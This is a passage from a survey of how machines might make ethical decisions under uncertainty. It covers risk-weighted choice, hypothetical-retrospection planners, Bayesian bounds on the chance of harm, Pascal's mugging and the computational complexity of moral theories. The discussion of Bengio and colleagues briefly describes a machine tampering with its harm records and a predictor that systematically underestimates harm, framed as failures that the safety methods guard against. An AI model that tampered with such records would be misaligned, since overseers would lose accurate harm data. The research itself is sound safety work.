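A better total also doesn't reduce the risk to any one patient. If the 100 choices affect 100 different people, about 20 of them end up with −2 when they could have had 2. If one patient faces all 100 choices, even a risk-weighted robot with r(p) = p² should gamble, because the whole series is worth about 266. The argument for risk neutrality is therefore much stronger when the same people face similar risks repeatedly.

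Thoma considers two reasons for framing a machine's choices from the user's side. First, it seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that makes sense only across a whole fleet. Second, people reasonably disagree about moral trade-offs, and letting them adjust their own machines avoids imposing one view on everyone. But Gogoll and Müller, whom Thoma cites, point out that individual settings can leave everyone worse off, since each car owner might choose a selfish setting even though all of them would prefer that everyone chose a more altruistic one.

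*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) presents a similar choice between agents that copy their users' attitudes to risk and agents whose attitudes developers set or tightly limit. It draws on the rules that govern financial advisers and lawyers. Buchak has proposed that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should by default choose for them as cautiously as a reasonable person might. This protects cautious people, but a bolder patient loses an average of 0.8 each time.

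Copying people's attitudes is also difficult because those attitudes conflict. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the abstract of a talk by Thoma, notes that people tend to treat small and large stakes inconsistently, and that expected utility theory gives no way to tell which attitude to correct. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if someone maximizes expected utility and would refuse an even bet to lose $100 or win $110 however rich they were, they must also refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or win any sum at all. Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the large one if the prize were a billion dollars.

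### Looking back from each outcome

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests imagining each way a decision could turn out and asking whether, looking back, the decision would still be defensible given what was known at the time. He calls this hypothetical retrospection. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) presents the first program that does this.

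They share Hansson's doubts about the alternatives. Expected utility requires a single scale for all outcomes, but it's unclear how many apples are worth a holiday in Hawaii. Forbidding every action that has some chance of breaking a rule would rule out far too much. Forbidding only actions that are likely enough to break a rule requires a probability limit, and if that limit rises with the expected benefit, the approach starts to turn into utilitarianism.

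Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, illustrate the method with a company that can make a beauty product or research a drug with a 0.5 chance of saving lives. The program builds an argument from each possible outcome, claiming that it was acceptable to choose the action that led there. An argument for a different action attacks this claim if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

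1. Did the other outcome turn out better, according to some moral theory?
2. Did the other action also have better prospects when the company made its choice?

| Outcome | Probability | Did another outcome turn out better? | Did that action have better prospects? | Attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty product | 1 | Yes, lives saved | Yes | Yes |
| Drug succeeds | 0.5 | No | – | No |
| Drug fails | 0.5 | Yes, a useful product | No | No |

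If the research fails, the company can defend its choice by saying that it took a good chance of saving lives, but it has no such defense for making the beauty product. To calculate an action's non-acceptability, the program multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of attacks on that outcome and adds up the results. The non-acceptability is 1 for the beauty product and 0 for the research, so the program chooses the research.

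The same reasoning favours the gamble over the sure 2. If the only moral theory is utilitarian, the program always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Nothing can attack that action, because no other had higher expected utility, and every action with lower expected utility has at least one outcome that is attacked. So hypothetical retrospection, in this form, doesn't make a machine more cautious. It gives a different answer only when the designer adds another theory or divides utilities into ranked classes.

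The 2023 tests show how a second theory can be applied. A university library's system has records showing that all the other students on a course borrowed the same book. It can use their data to recommend the book to a student who has a test the next morning. The recommendation would raise her chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, with a 0.05 chance that the other students find out their data was used. If passing counts 1 and discovery −1, the expected utility of recommending the book is 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49. This is higher than the 0.3 for not recommending it, so the system recommends the book. If discovery counts −5, the expected utility of recommending it falls to 0.29, and the system does not recommend it.

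When the experimenters counted only the student's result but added a ban on misusing data, the ban led to attacks on every outcome of recommending. The utilitarian theory led to attacks on only one outcome of keeping quiet, the student failing, which has a probability of 0.7. The system therefore kept quiet, although both choices faced objections.

Ranked classes are meant for goods that are hard to compare. If a holiday in Hawaii is in a higher class than an apple, no number of apples can outweigh it. But Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that goods in the higher class then take priority however improbable they are. A machine would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a one in a billion chance of the holiday.

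Counting attacks also makes an option's non-acceptability depend on how the designer divides up the outcomes. If the company lists "the drug saves some lives" and "the drug saves many lives" as separate outcomes, both attack the beauty product, and its non-acceptability rises from 1 to 2 even though the chance of success hasn't changed. That makes no difference here, but it could decide the result when theories disagree.

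### From single choices to plans

The 2025 paper extends the method to plans with several steps. It uses a Markov decision process, which models step-by-step choices with states, actions and transition probabilities, but replaces the single reward with a separate measure for each moral theory. Designers can rank the theories or leave them equal. If a higher-ranked theory favours a plan, attacks on that plan from lower-ranked theories don't count.

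The planner works in two stages:

1. It searches forward from the starting state and scores partial plans on every theory and on cost, beginning with rough estimates and correcting them as it looks further ahead. It drops plans that exceed a budget, and plans that another plan beats on one measure and at least matches on the rest.
2. It lists every way each remaining plan could unfold, builds the arguments, and picks the plan with the lowest non-acceptability. If plans tie, it picks the cheapest.

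The budget is meant to keep moral considerations from completely overriding the machine's other goals. Kolker and colleagues give the example of an investment manager that, without one, could keep donating to charity until the business went bankrupt.

One test case is an old puzzle about a diabetic called Hal, who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simplest version, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each of two hours if he waits. If he steals, the chance is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies and 0.1 that both die. If each death has a utility of −10, the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting. A utilitarian machine would therefore steal, while one with an absolute ban on theft would wait.

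The experiments used a longer version with 10-minute steps, a chance of arrest and the option of leaving money. One theory counted only Hal's welfare and another counted only Carla's.

| Theories | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal first | Steal | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on theft equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal and a ban on theft without compensation equal, Carla lower | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

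Under Kolker and colleagues' definition, the objections behind the 0.109 must come from cases where Carla dies, because the chosen plan is also the best one for Hal and so his theory can't attack it. This also explains why the figure drops to 0 when Hal's theory ranks first. Kolker and colleagues instead suggest that the 0.109 probably comes from cases where Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway.

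Each run took less than a tenth of a second, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, and the search examined at least 243 of them. The number of ways a plan can unfold grows exponentially with its length, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. The planner responded sensibly to changes in the ranking, but the tests covered only one dilemma with invented probabilities.

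### When the probabilities are uncertain too

Everything so far assumes that the robot knows the chance is 0.8. The 2023 program also accepts verbal estimates, using ranges that the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent drew up, in which "probable" means 63 to 87 percent. If the gamble will "probably" succeed, its expected value lies between 6 × 0.63 − 2 = 1.78 and 6 × 0.87 − 2 = 3.22, so it may be worse or better than the guaranteed 2.

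An experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961 gives one reason to use a set of probabilities here, as Greaves does for complex cluelessness. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think fewer than 30 balls are black. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think more than 30 are black. No single probability of drawing black fits both choices, which people seem to make because they prefer bets whose odds they know.

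Several rules can choose between actions when there is a set of probabilities:

| Rule | Sure option | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum expected value | 2 | 1.78 | Sure option |
| Highest midpoint of the range | 2 | 2.5 | Gamble |
| Smallest possible shortfall from the better option | 1.22 | 0.22 | Gamble |
| Reject only options that are worse on every probability | – | – | Either |

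In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the cautious rule in the top row. The rule resembles maximin but applies to probabilities instead of outcomes, so it still accepts a gamble whose worst plausible odds are good enough.

One objection to this rule is that it can make a machine avoid free information. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the chance that a patient carries a certain gene is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. An honest nurse reports that either the coin landed heads and the patient has the gene, or neither is true. The chance of heads, which was exactly 0.5, must now equal the chance of the gene, so it could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A cautious machine with a bet on heads might therefore pay not to hear the report.

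Permissive rules, like the one in the bottom row, have trouble with sequences of choices. Adam Elga (2010) describes two bets on the same event. One loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5. But if the chance of the event is known only to be between 0.1 and 0.8, a permissive rule lets a machine refuse each bet as it comes and end up with nothing. The machine could avoid this by judging the two bets together, but only if it knew the second was coming.

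The range itself also needs a justification. If the evidence doesn't support a probability of exactly 0.75, it's hard to see how it could support endpoints of exactly 0.63 and 0.87. A very wide range isn't a safe alternative, because a machine that starts with every probability from 0 to 1 may still have that whole range however much evidence it gets.

### Limiting the chance of harm

A machine can avoid choosing the range by hand if it keeps a list of theories about how the world works and weights each one by the evidence for it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses such a list to calculate an upper limit on the chance that an action will cause harm.

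Suppose one of several competing theories is right, but we don't know which. Averaging their forecasts can hide a correct warning from a minority of them. Acting on the most alarming forecast is safe but may rule out every action. The proposed solution is to use the most alarming forecast among the theories that remain plausible.

Bayes' rule supplies the plausibility. A theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability, which it had before the evidence, times the probability it gave to that evidence. Suppose the robot has three theories about an action (the numbers are invented):

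| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The average forecast is the sum of the products, 0.102. A simple version of the method picks the theory with the largest product, B, and uses its forecast, 0.20, as the cautious forecast. If the robot rejects actions with more than a 0.15 chance of harm, it would allow this one using the average forecast but reject it using the cautious one. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the cautious forecast is at least as high as the true chance of harm. But they don't show how many observations are enough, and a robot's own actions usually change what it observes.

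A stronger result does not assume independence. The machine ranks theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest forecast among these theories. If α is 0.1, the robot keeps A and B, and the limit is 0.20. If α is 0.04, it also keeps C, and the limit is 0.90.

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step, provided that

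α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

It works because the true theory is unlikely to generate evidence that counts heavily against it. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the three theories started with equal priors, a 95 percent guarantee would require α to be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. With 1,000 equally likely theories, α would have to be below 0.00005, and the machine would have to heed some very implausible warnings.

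The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list, that the machine can calculate the posteriors exactly, and that someone has defined harm as an event that either happens or doesn't. It doesn't require utilities, but it treats a bruise and a death alike if both count as harm.

A theory about harm and a theory about *recorded* harm make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. If the records fail, the evidence will favour the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, the machine very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. It can therefore avoid tampering with the records if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

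One test of the method used a game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options and learns how much reward each gives. If a reward exceeds a set limit, the game "explodes" and ends. With a low α, the agent rarely caused an explosion but collected little reward, because the guardrail rejected almost everything. With α close to 1, it caused explosions often. At intermediate values, the method did about as well as averaging the theories' forecasts, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

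The game also showed that limiting the risk of each action may not keep the total risk low. An agent that takes a 10 percent risk at each of 25 steps has a 93 percent chance of dying. Many agents died even with a guardrail that used the true probabilities, when it allowed risks of up to 10 percent per action.

No real machine could list all plausible theories and calculate their posteriors exactly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore consider a neural network trained to approximate them. They ask whether training could produce a network that systematically underestimates harm, and prove that

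P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, they group randomly initialized networks by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. (These values are invented.)

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates. C is expected to be small because training never rewards a network for what its predictions bring about. The training data also records "the company said its product is safe" as a fact about what the company said, so the network has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. But these are arguments, not measurements, and if C is large, the bound is weak.

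The two results cover different failures. The 2024 bound concerns the true chance of harm but assumes exact calculation. The 2026 bound allows for imperfect training but measures danger by the ideal posterior, so it gives no protection if the data contain too little information about a hazard. It also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with other safeguards so that each can compensate for the others' failures.

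### Tiny chances of enormous value

Treating harm as a yes-or-no event stops any single outcome from dominating the calculation, which can happen with expected value. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep his word is one in 10 quadrillion, the promise is worth 100 happy days in expectation. That is more than the wallet is worth, and if Pascal were more sceptical, the mugger could promise more.

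The other rules don't solve the problem. With r(p) = p², the mugger only has to promise a much larger reward. An agent using maximin ignores promises, but it gives in to any threat worse than every other possible outcome, however unlikely the mugger is to carry it out.

Pascal could reply that larger promises are less believable. If the probability falls at least as fast as the reward grows, raising the offer doesn't help the mugger. But *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that the probability falls too slowly for one kind of idealized machine, which considers every computable theory of its environment and gives simpler theories higher probability. Roughly, each extra bit in the shortest program for a theory halves the theory's probability. But a slightly longer program can describe a vastly larger number, so the possible rewards grow much faster than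 the probabilities shrink.

The sum that defines an action's expected utility can fail to have a value. Suppose that outcome *n* has probability 1/2ⁿ and its utility is 2ⁿ if *n* is odd and −2ⁿ if *n* is even. The terms are then 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and their running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A machine considering such an action can't compare its expected utility with that of another action.

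De Blanc's proof applies if utility is unbounded, computable and depends only on what the machine perceives. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already shown, in a similar setting, that a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities only if it is bounded. De Blanc mentions several ways to avoid the result, such as considering fewer theories, but suggests bounding utility may be the simplest.

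Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the difficulty doesn't depend on maximizing expected value. Suppose someone is certain to live one more happy year, and can repeatedly trade their current prospect for ten times as many years at 99.9 percent of the current probability. Each trade looks good. After 50,000 trades, they have about a 2 in 10²² chance of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and will almost certainly die at once.

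Any theory has one of three unattractive implications. A reckless theory implies that every trade is acceptable and so is the final result. A timid theory implies that some trade is unacceptable, however large the gain and however small the added risk. A non-transitive theory implies that each trade is acceptable but the final result is not, and a machine that followed it could end up trading in circles.

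Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. It would be timid to go without toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you might win the lottery tomorrow.

### Three responses and their costs

Bounding utility means setting a limit that no outcome's value can exceed. If the best possible outcome is worth 1, a one in 10 quadrillion chance of anything is worth at most one 10-quadrillionth, which is too little to justify Pascal handing over his wallet. A bound also keeps every expected-utility sum finite. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* sets out another argument for a bound, from the economist Robert Aumann. If utility is unbounded, then however small the chance of winning, some prize would make it right to give up a long and happy life for a gamble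 between that prize and death.

That paper replies that the argument fails if a long and happy life has infinite utility, since no finite prize could then compensate for risking it. But this would make the machine extremely cautious, because any increase in the chance of losing such a life would outweigh every finite benefit, including anything from the shops.

Bounded utility is timid too, though less so. Suppose saving *n* lives has a utility of n/(n + 1,000), which never reaches 1. Saving a million people for certain is worth 0.999001. A 99.9 percent chance of saving a billion is worth 0.998999, so the machine would save the million, giving up a 99.9 percent chance of saving 999 million more to avoid a 0.1 percent chance of saving nobody. If the utility depends on all the good in the world, the value of a rescue also depends on unrelated facts. Saving 1,000 people is worth 0.5 if nobody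 else has been saved, but only about 0.000001 if a million already have.

A bound on utility also doesn't guarantee a best action. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a machine that should act eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. For example, acting at step *t* might be worth 1 − 1/t, and never acting might be worth 0. To guarantee that a best policy exists, the paper requires utility to be continuous, which rules out cases like this.

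Another response is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. People already ignore many remote possibilities, and an online *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* notes that ignoring tiny probabilities protects us from Pascal's mugging. Doing so also leaves ordinary decisions almost unchanged.

However, if a machine ignores outcomes below a probability threshold, its choice can depend on how it describes its options. With a threshold of one in a million, it would ignore a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal fall if its designer listed 20 equally likely kinds of fall separately. Small risks also add up. If a million robots each ignore a one in two million chance of killing someone, the chance of at least one death is 39 percent. A designer who uses this rule should therefore apply the threshold to the whole fleet's policy and group similar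 outcomes together, although deciding which outcomes are similar takes judgment.

The last response is to accept that tiny chances of enormous value can be decisive. The best argument for it is that the alternatives are worse, since a timid theory requires rejecting a trade that multiplies the benefit any number of times for a tiny added risk. Someone who accepts this conclusion also doesn't always have to pay the mugger. Pascal might have an equally good chance of an equally large reward if he keeps the wallet, or a better chance if he gives the money to medical research.

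The drawback is that a machine's choices then depend on the probabilities it is least able to check. Nobody can test whether a chance is one in 10 quadrillion or one in 1,000 quadrillion, but the difference changes the expected value by a factor of 100. A machine that reasons this way would also be easy to manipulate, since anyone who talks to it can make up larger stakes. And if it considers every computable theory and its utility function meets de Blanc's conditions, it can't follow the rule at all, because the expected values don't exist.

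## How much computation does the evaluation take?

A machine that has outcomes, probabilities, utilities and a rule for combining them still has to finish the calculation before it must act. The e-puck's consequence engine had half a second, which was enough to simulate about 30 actions. If the robot could also carry out those actions in any combination, it would have 2³⁰ − 1 combinations to compare, or about a billion. Simulating them all would take 207 days if each took as long as a single action.

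Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies this analysis to the main moral theories and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

### Easy, hard and impossible problems

Complexity theorists count a program's steps rather than seconds, because the number of steps doesn't depend on the computer's speed. They study how this number grows with *n*, the size of the input, such as the number of actions. Looking at each action once takes about n steps, and comparing each action with every other takes about n². Both are polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Trying every combination of actions takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is exponential. Each extra action doubles the number of steps, so a computer that is 1,000 times faster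 can handle only about ten more actions in the same time.

Theorists sort problems into classes:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Computer scientists call these tractable and call slower ones intractable.
- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Is there a combination of actions worth at least 100?" is an example if the value of any one combination is easy to work out.
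- A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for every problem in NP.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The time can be enormous, since a counter with only 50 binary digits can count past a quadrillion.
- A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

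A problem is complete for a class, as in "PSPACE-complete", if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, there is a proof that P differs from the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Nobody has proved that any problem in NP, or even in PSPACE, lies outside P. Most computer scientists believe that many of these problems are outside P. The results below rely on that belief when they treat NP-hard problems as intractable.

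### From one action to a combination

Stenseke begins with a machine that has an oracle, an imaginary source that gives the value of an action's outcome in a single step. To choose among n actions, the machine queries the oracle once for each and stores the best so far, which takes n queries. If it needs a separate query for each of several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, the total is the number of actions times the number of values, so ten actions and five values take 50 queries.

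Uncertainty adds little computation if the oracle also supplies the probabilities. With ten actions and four possible outcomes for each, the machine has 40 outcomes to process. Stenseke points out that picking the action with the highest expected value takes about as long as picking the one with the best worst case, so a designer has no reason to prefer either rule for its speed.

The work grows much faster when the machine can combine actions. Four actions give 15 possible combinations, or 64 possible plans if the order matters. Order often matters in a ward, where locking a bed's wheels before a patient stands up is very different from locking them afterwards.

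| Actions available | Choose one | Choose any combination | Choose a combination and its order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 30 | 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7.2 × 10³² |

At a billion combinations a second, checking every combination of 50 actions would take 13 days, and checking every combination of 60 would take 37 years, even if order didn't matter. (Stenseke mistakenly gives 37 billion years for 60.) Limiting the length of the plan greatly reduces the number of combinations. If the machine can take at most two of ten actions, it has 55 combinations to consider, or 100 if order matters.

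The machine has to try every combination of actions only if the combinations' values follow no pattern. In that case, any combination it skips might be the best. Stenseke's example is a salad bar where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple each taste good but are horrible together. If the values of the ingredients added up, a diner could get the best salad by taking every ingredient with a positive value. Most real choices probably fall between these extremes. Suppose 30 actions affect one another only in pairs. A designer can then describe the values of all the roughly one billion combinations with 465 numbers, one for each action and one for each pair. But finding the best combination from those numbers is still NP-hard in general.

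### Finding the probabilities

A machine without an oracle must calculate how likely each outcome is. One way, used in the Utilibot proposal, is with a Bayesian network, which records how each variable depends on a few others. Stenseke gives an example with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is raining, whether the train operators are stressed and whether there is a runaway trolley. Eight such variables have only 256 combinations of values, so a computer can go through them all almost instantly.

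Larger networks are also easy if they form a chain. Suppose that a sleeping pill makes a patient drowsy with probability 0.3. A drowsy patient is unsteady with probability 0.6 and an alert one with probability 0.1. An unsteady patient falls with probability 0.2 and a steady one with probability 0.02. (The numbers are invented.) The machine can work along the chain:

- P(unsteady) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25
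- P(fall) = 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.065

Each further link adds two multiplications, so a chain of 50 yes-or-no variables takes about 100 multiplications, even though the variables have more than a quadrillion combinations of values. The number stays small because the machine can discard the information about the patient's drowsiness once it has calculated the chance that she is unsteady.

In a network where many variables affect many others, the machine may not be able to discard any information. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, because a network can encode Boolean satisfiability, the problem of determining whether some setting of yes-or-no variables meets a list of conditions. The encoding gives every variable a probability of 0.5 and adds a node for each condition, plus a final node that is true exactly when all the conditions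 hold. If three of the roughly one million settings of 20 variables meet the conditions, the final node has a probability of about three in a million, and if none does, its probability is exactly 0. So a machine that could always calculate this probability quickly could also quickly solve any Boolean satisfiability problem, and therefore every problem in NP.

Even a rough answer can be hard to compute. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard in general. When a machine starts from known causes, it can simulate a network 10,000 times and usually estimate the chance of a fall to within one percentage point. But to infer the causes of an observed effect, this simple method has to discard every run in which the effect didn't occur. If the effect has a one in a billion chance, all 10,000 runs will probably be discarded. Cleverer methods waste fewer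 runs, but the proof implies that none of them is both fast and accurate on every network, if P and NP differ.

Dagum and Luby found in 1997 that approximation takes only polynomial time if the network contains no conditional probabilities close to 0. Other methods are fast when the network is nearly a tree. Stenseke warns that a network simplified to meet such conditions may leave out real causes. A designer who removes the link between a patient's new medicine and her balance gets a quicker forecast, but it may be wrong because it ignores the medicine's effect.

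### Choosing step by step

A machine that acts many times can sometimes find the best plan without listing every alternative. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. Suppose a table gives the probability of every move between 100 states under each of four actions, and the machine will act 50 times. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of actions, but the machine doesn't need to check them all. It can find the best last action in each state and the value of that action, use those values to find the best action one step earlier, and continue back to the start. Each step takes 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 multiplications, so all 50 take 2 million. This method finds the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the table.

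This shortcut works for expected value because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the machine got there. It can fail for other rules, such as the risk-weighted rule, under which the best overall plan can include a step that isn't the best choice once the machine reaches it. Hypothetical retrospection compares complete histories, so the planner that Kolker and colleagues built has to list every way a plan could unfold.

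The size of the table is often the main obstacle. A designer would normally describe a ward by yes-or-no facts, such as whether each patient is awake and whether each corridor is clear. This description stays short, but each fact doubles the number of states, so fifty facts produce more than a quadrillion. Stenseke calls Markov decision processes generally intractable, which fits compact descriptions but not complete tables. Martin Mundhenk and colleagues showed in 2000 that the problem's complexity ranges from inside P to complete for EXPSPACE, depending on the version. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

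Planning is harder still when the machine can't see the whole state. A robot may not know whether a patient is dizzy, only whether she is holding the rail. It then needs a plan that covers every series of observations. With two possible observations after each action and ten decisions to make, the plan must name an action at 1,023 points. If two actions are available each time, the number of possible plans has 308 digits. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Omid Madani and colleagues proved in 2003 that with no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable in general.

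The second result concerns exact answers about an endless future, and discounting makes it less serious. If each step is worth at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, everything after step 1,000 is worth at most 0.0043 in total. A machine that accepts an error of that size can stop there, which makes its problem decidable, though still PSPACE-complete.

Stenseke also describes a kindergarten manager with more children than babysitters. An unwatched child may get into mischief, so the manager has to decide which children to watch at each moment. Mathematicians call this the restless bandit problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that it is PSPACE-hard even if every child's behaviour is perfectly predictable. It is just as hard to tell whether any schedule achieves anything, so finding a good approximation is also intractable in general. A robot that divides its attention among patients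 whose conditions change while it is elsewhere faces much the same problem.

### Do rules take less work than results?

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, stated the condition an action has to satisfy under each of hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, then analysed how long each condition takes to meet. Hedonism was the easiest. Consequentialism and deontology belonged to equivalent complexity classes, contrary to the common assumption that following moral rules takes less computation than working out results. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that consequentialism and deontology both took exponential time in the worst case.

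Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel got a very different result in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. They asked how hard it is to judge a finished plan, which is a sequence of actions with fully predictable effects. The modeller gives each action and each fact about the world a utility, and a plan's value is the sum of the utilities of the facts that hold at its end. The table shows six principles and what they imply in two well-known cases. In one, an onlooker can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it.

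| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking | Divert the trolley? | Push the man? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | None of its actions is bad in itself | Linear time | Yes | No |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable state has a higher value | PSPACE-complete | Yes | Yes |
| Do no harm | Skipping some of its actions would not avoid any of the final harms | co-NP-complete | No | No |
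| Asimov's first law | No other plan would avoid any of the final harms | PSPACE-complete | No | No |
| No harm as a means | None of the final harms helps to achieve the goal | co-NP-complete | Yes | No |
| Double effect | It meets the first and fifth conditions, aims at something good and nothing bad, and ends with a positive value | co-NP-complete | Yes | No |

The deontological check is easy to compute because the machine only reads a label on each action. For example, pushing the man is impermissible because the modeller gave pushing a utility of −1. The time needed is linear in the number of actions, so twice as many actions take twice as long to check.

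For the utilitarian check, the machine may have to search for a better plan, which could be extremely long. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million states, and the only route to the best one might pass through nearly all of them. In their proof, Lindner and colleagues give the machine a guaranteed benefit of 1, plus a second benefit of 1 that it can collect only by solving another planning problem. Taking just the guaranteed benefit is permissible only if the other problem has no solution. Judging this simple plan is therefore as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, which was already known to be PSPACE-complete.

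The do-no-harm check considers only the plan's own actions, but the machine has to consider skipping any set of them, because skipping just one may change nothing, as with the two trolleys blocking a fire door. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million such sets. One set is enough to prove a plan impermissible, but proving it permissible may require ruling out all of them. The check is therefore in co-NP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof.

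Checking for harm as a means works similarly, except that the machine removes effects instead of actions. Lindner and colleagues imagine a plan that lights a room with both a lamp and a candle. Removing the light from one of them changes nothing, but removing the light from both leaves the room dark, so the light was a means to seeing.

Reynolds's paper and the one by Lindner and colleagues analyse different tasks, though Stenseke and Balkenius call the two sets of findings conflicting. A complexity class applies to a precisely stated task, not to a moral theory. If a machine had to work out for itself whether an action violates a duty, applying deontology could be much harder than reading a label. For instance, one version of Kant's test requires forecasting what would happen to a whole society if everyone acted the same way.

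The table also shows that rules aren't always easier to check than results. Asimov's first law is a rule, but it is as hard to check as utilitarianism because both compare the plan with every alternative. The last condition of double effect is easy to check, even though it depends entirely on results, because the machine runs through the plan once and adds up the utilities at the end. Utilitarianism takes more computation here because it requires the best result. A theory that required only a good enough result, like the satisficing model of Wyner and colleagues, could be as quick to check as deontology in this setting.

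These results also concern judging an existing plan. A deontological robot still has to find a plan that gets its work done with permissible actions. If all its actions are permissible, this is the ordinary planning problem, which is PSPACE-complete.

### Doing the work in advance

Stenseke and Balkenius measured how much a machine can save by storing its conclusions as rules. They simulated ten situations, each with several possible actions whose values were random whole numbers from −40 to 40. An agent didn't know an action's value until it had tried it. They ran three algorithms for 300 decisions each and counted steps rather than seconds:

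- The explorer tried every action in a situation, then compared all the values each time the situation came up and chose the highest.
- The exploiter repeated any action that it already knew to have a positive value, and tried something new only if it knew of none.
- The hybrid worked like the explorer, but once it had found the best action in a situation, it stored a rule to take that action whenever the situation came up again.

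The explorer, the exploiter and the hybrid all approached their best average results after about 100 decisions. The explorer and the hybrid found the best actions, but the hybrid used one twentieth of the explorer's computation. The exploiter was faster than the explorer but found only acceptable actions.

That saving depends on repetition. Suppose a situation has 20 actions (an invented number) and comes up 30 times. Comparing all the values every time takes 600 comparisons. Comparing them once and then using a rule takes 20 comparisons and 29 look-ups. If every situation came up only once, the rule would save nothing, and if the values changed, it could keep the machine repeating a mistake. The agents also learned by carrying out each action, so the method is suitable only where no action is disastrous. Stenseke and Balkenius describe the hybrid as a form of rule consequentialism, and its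 rules are stored answers to consequentialist calculations. The experiment shows that reusing an answer takes little computation, but it doesn't compare how much computation it takes to find out what our duties are with how much it takes to find out what our actions lead to.

A machine that will meet new situations needs rules that cover more than the cases it has seen. Stenseke discusses a theory of learning introduced by Leslie Valiant in 1984, which gives the number of examples that are enough to pick a reliable rule from a list:

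number of examples = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

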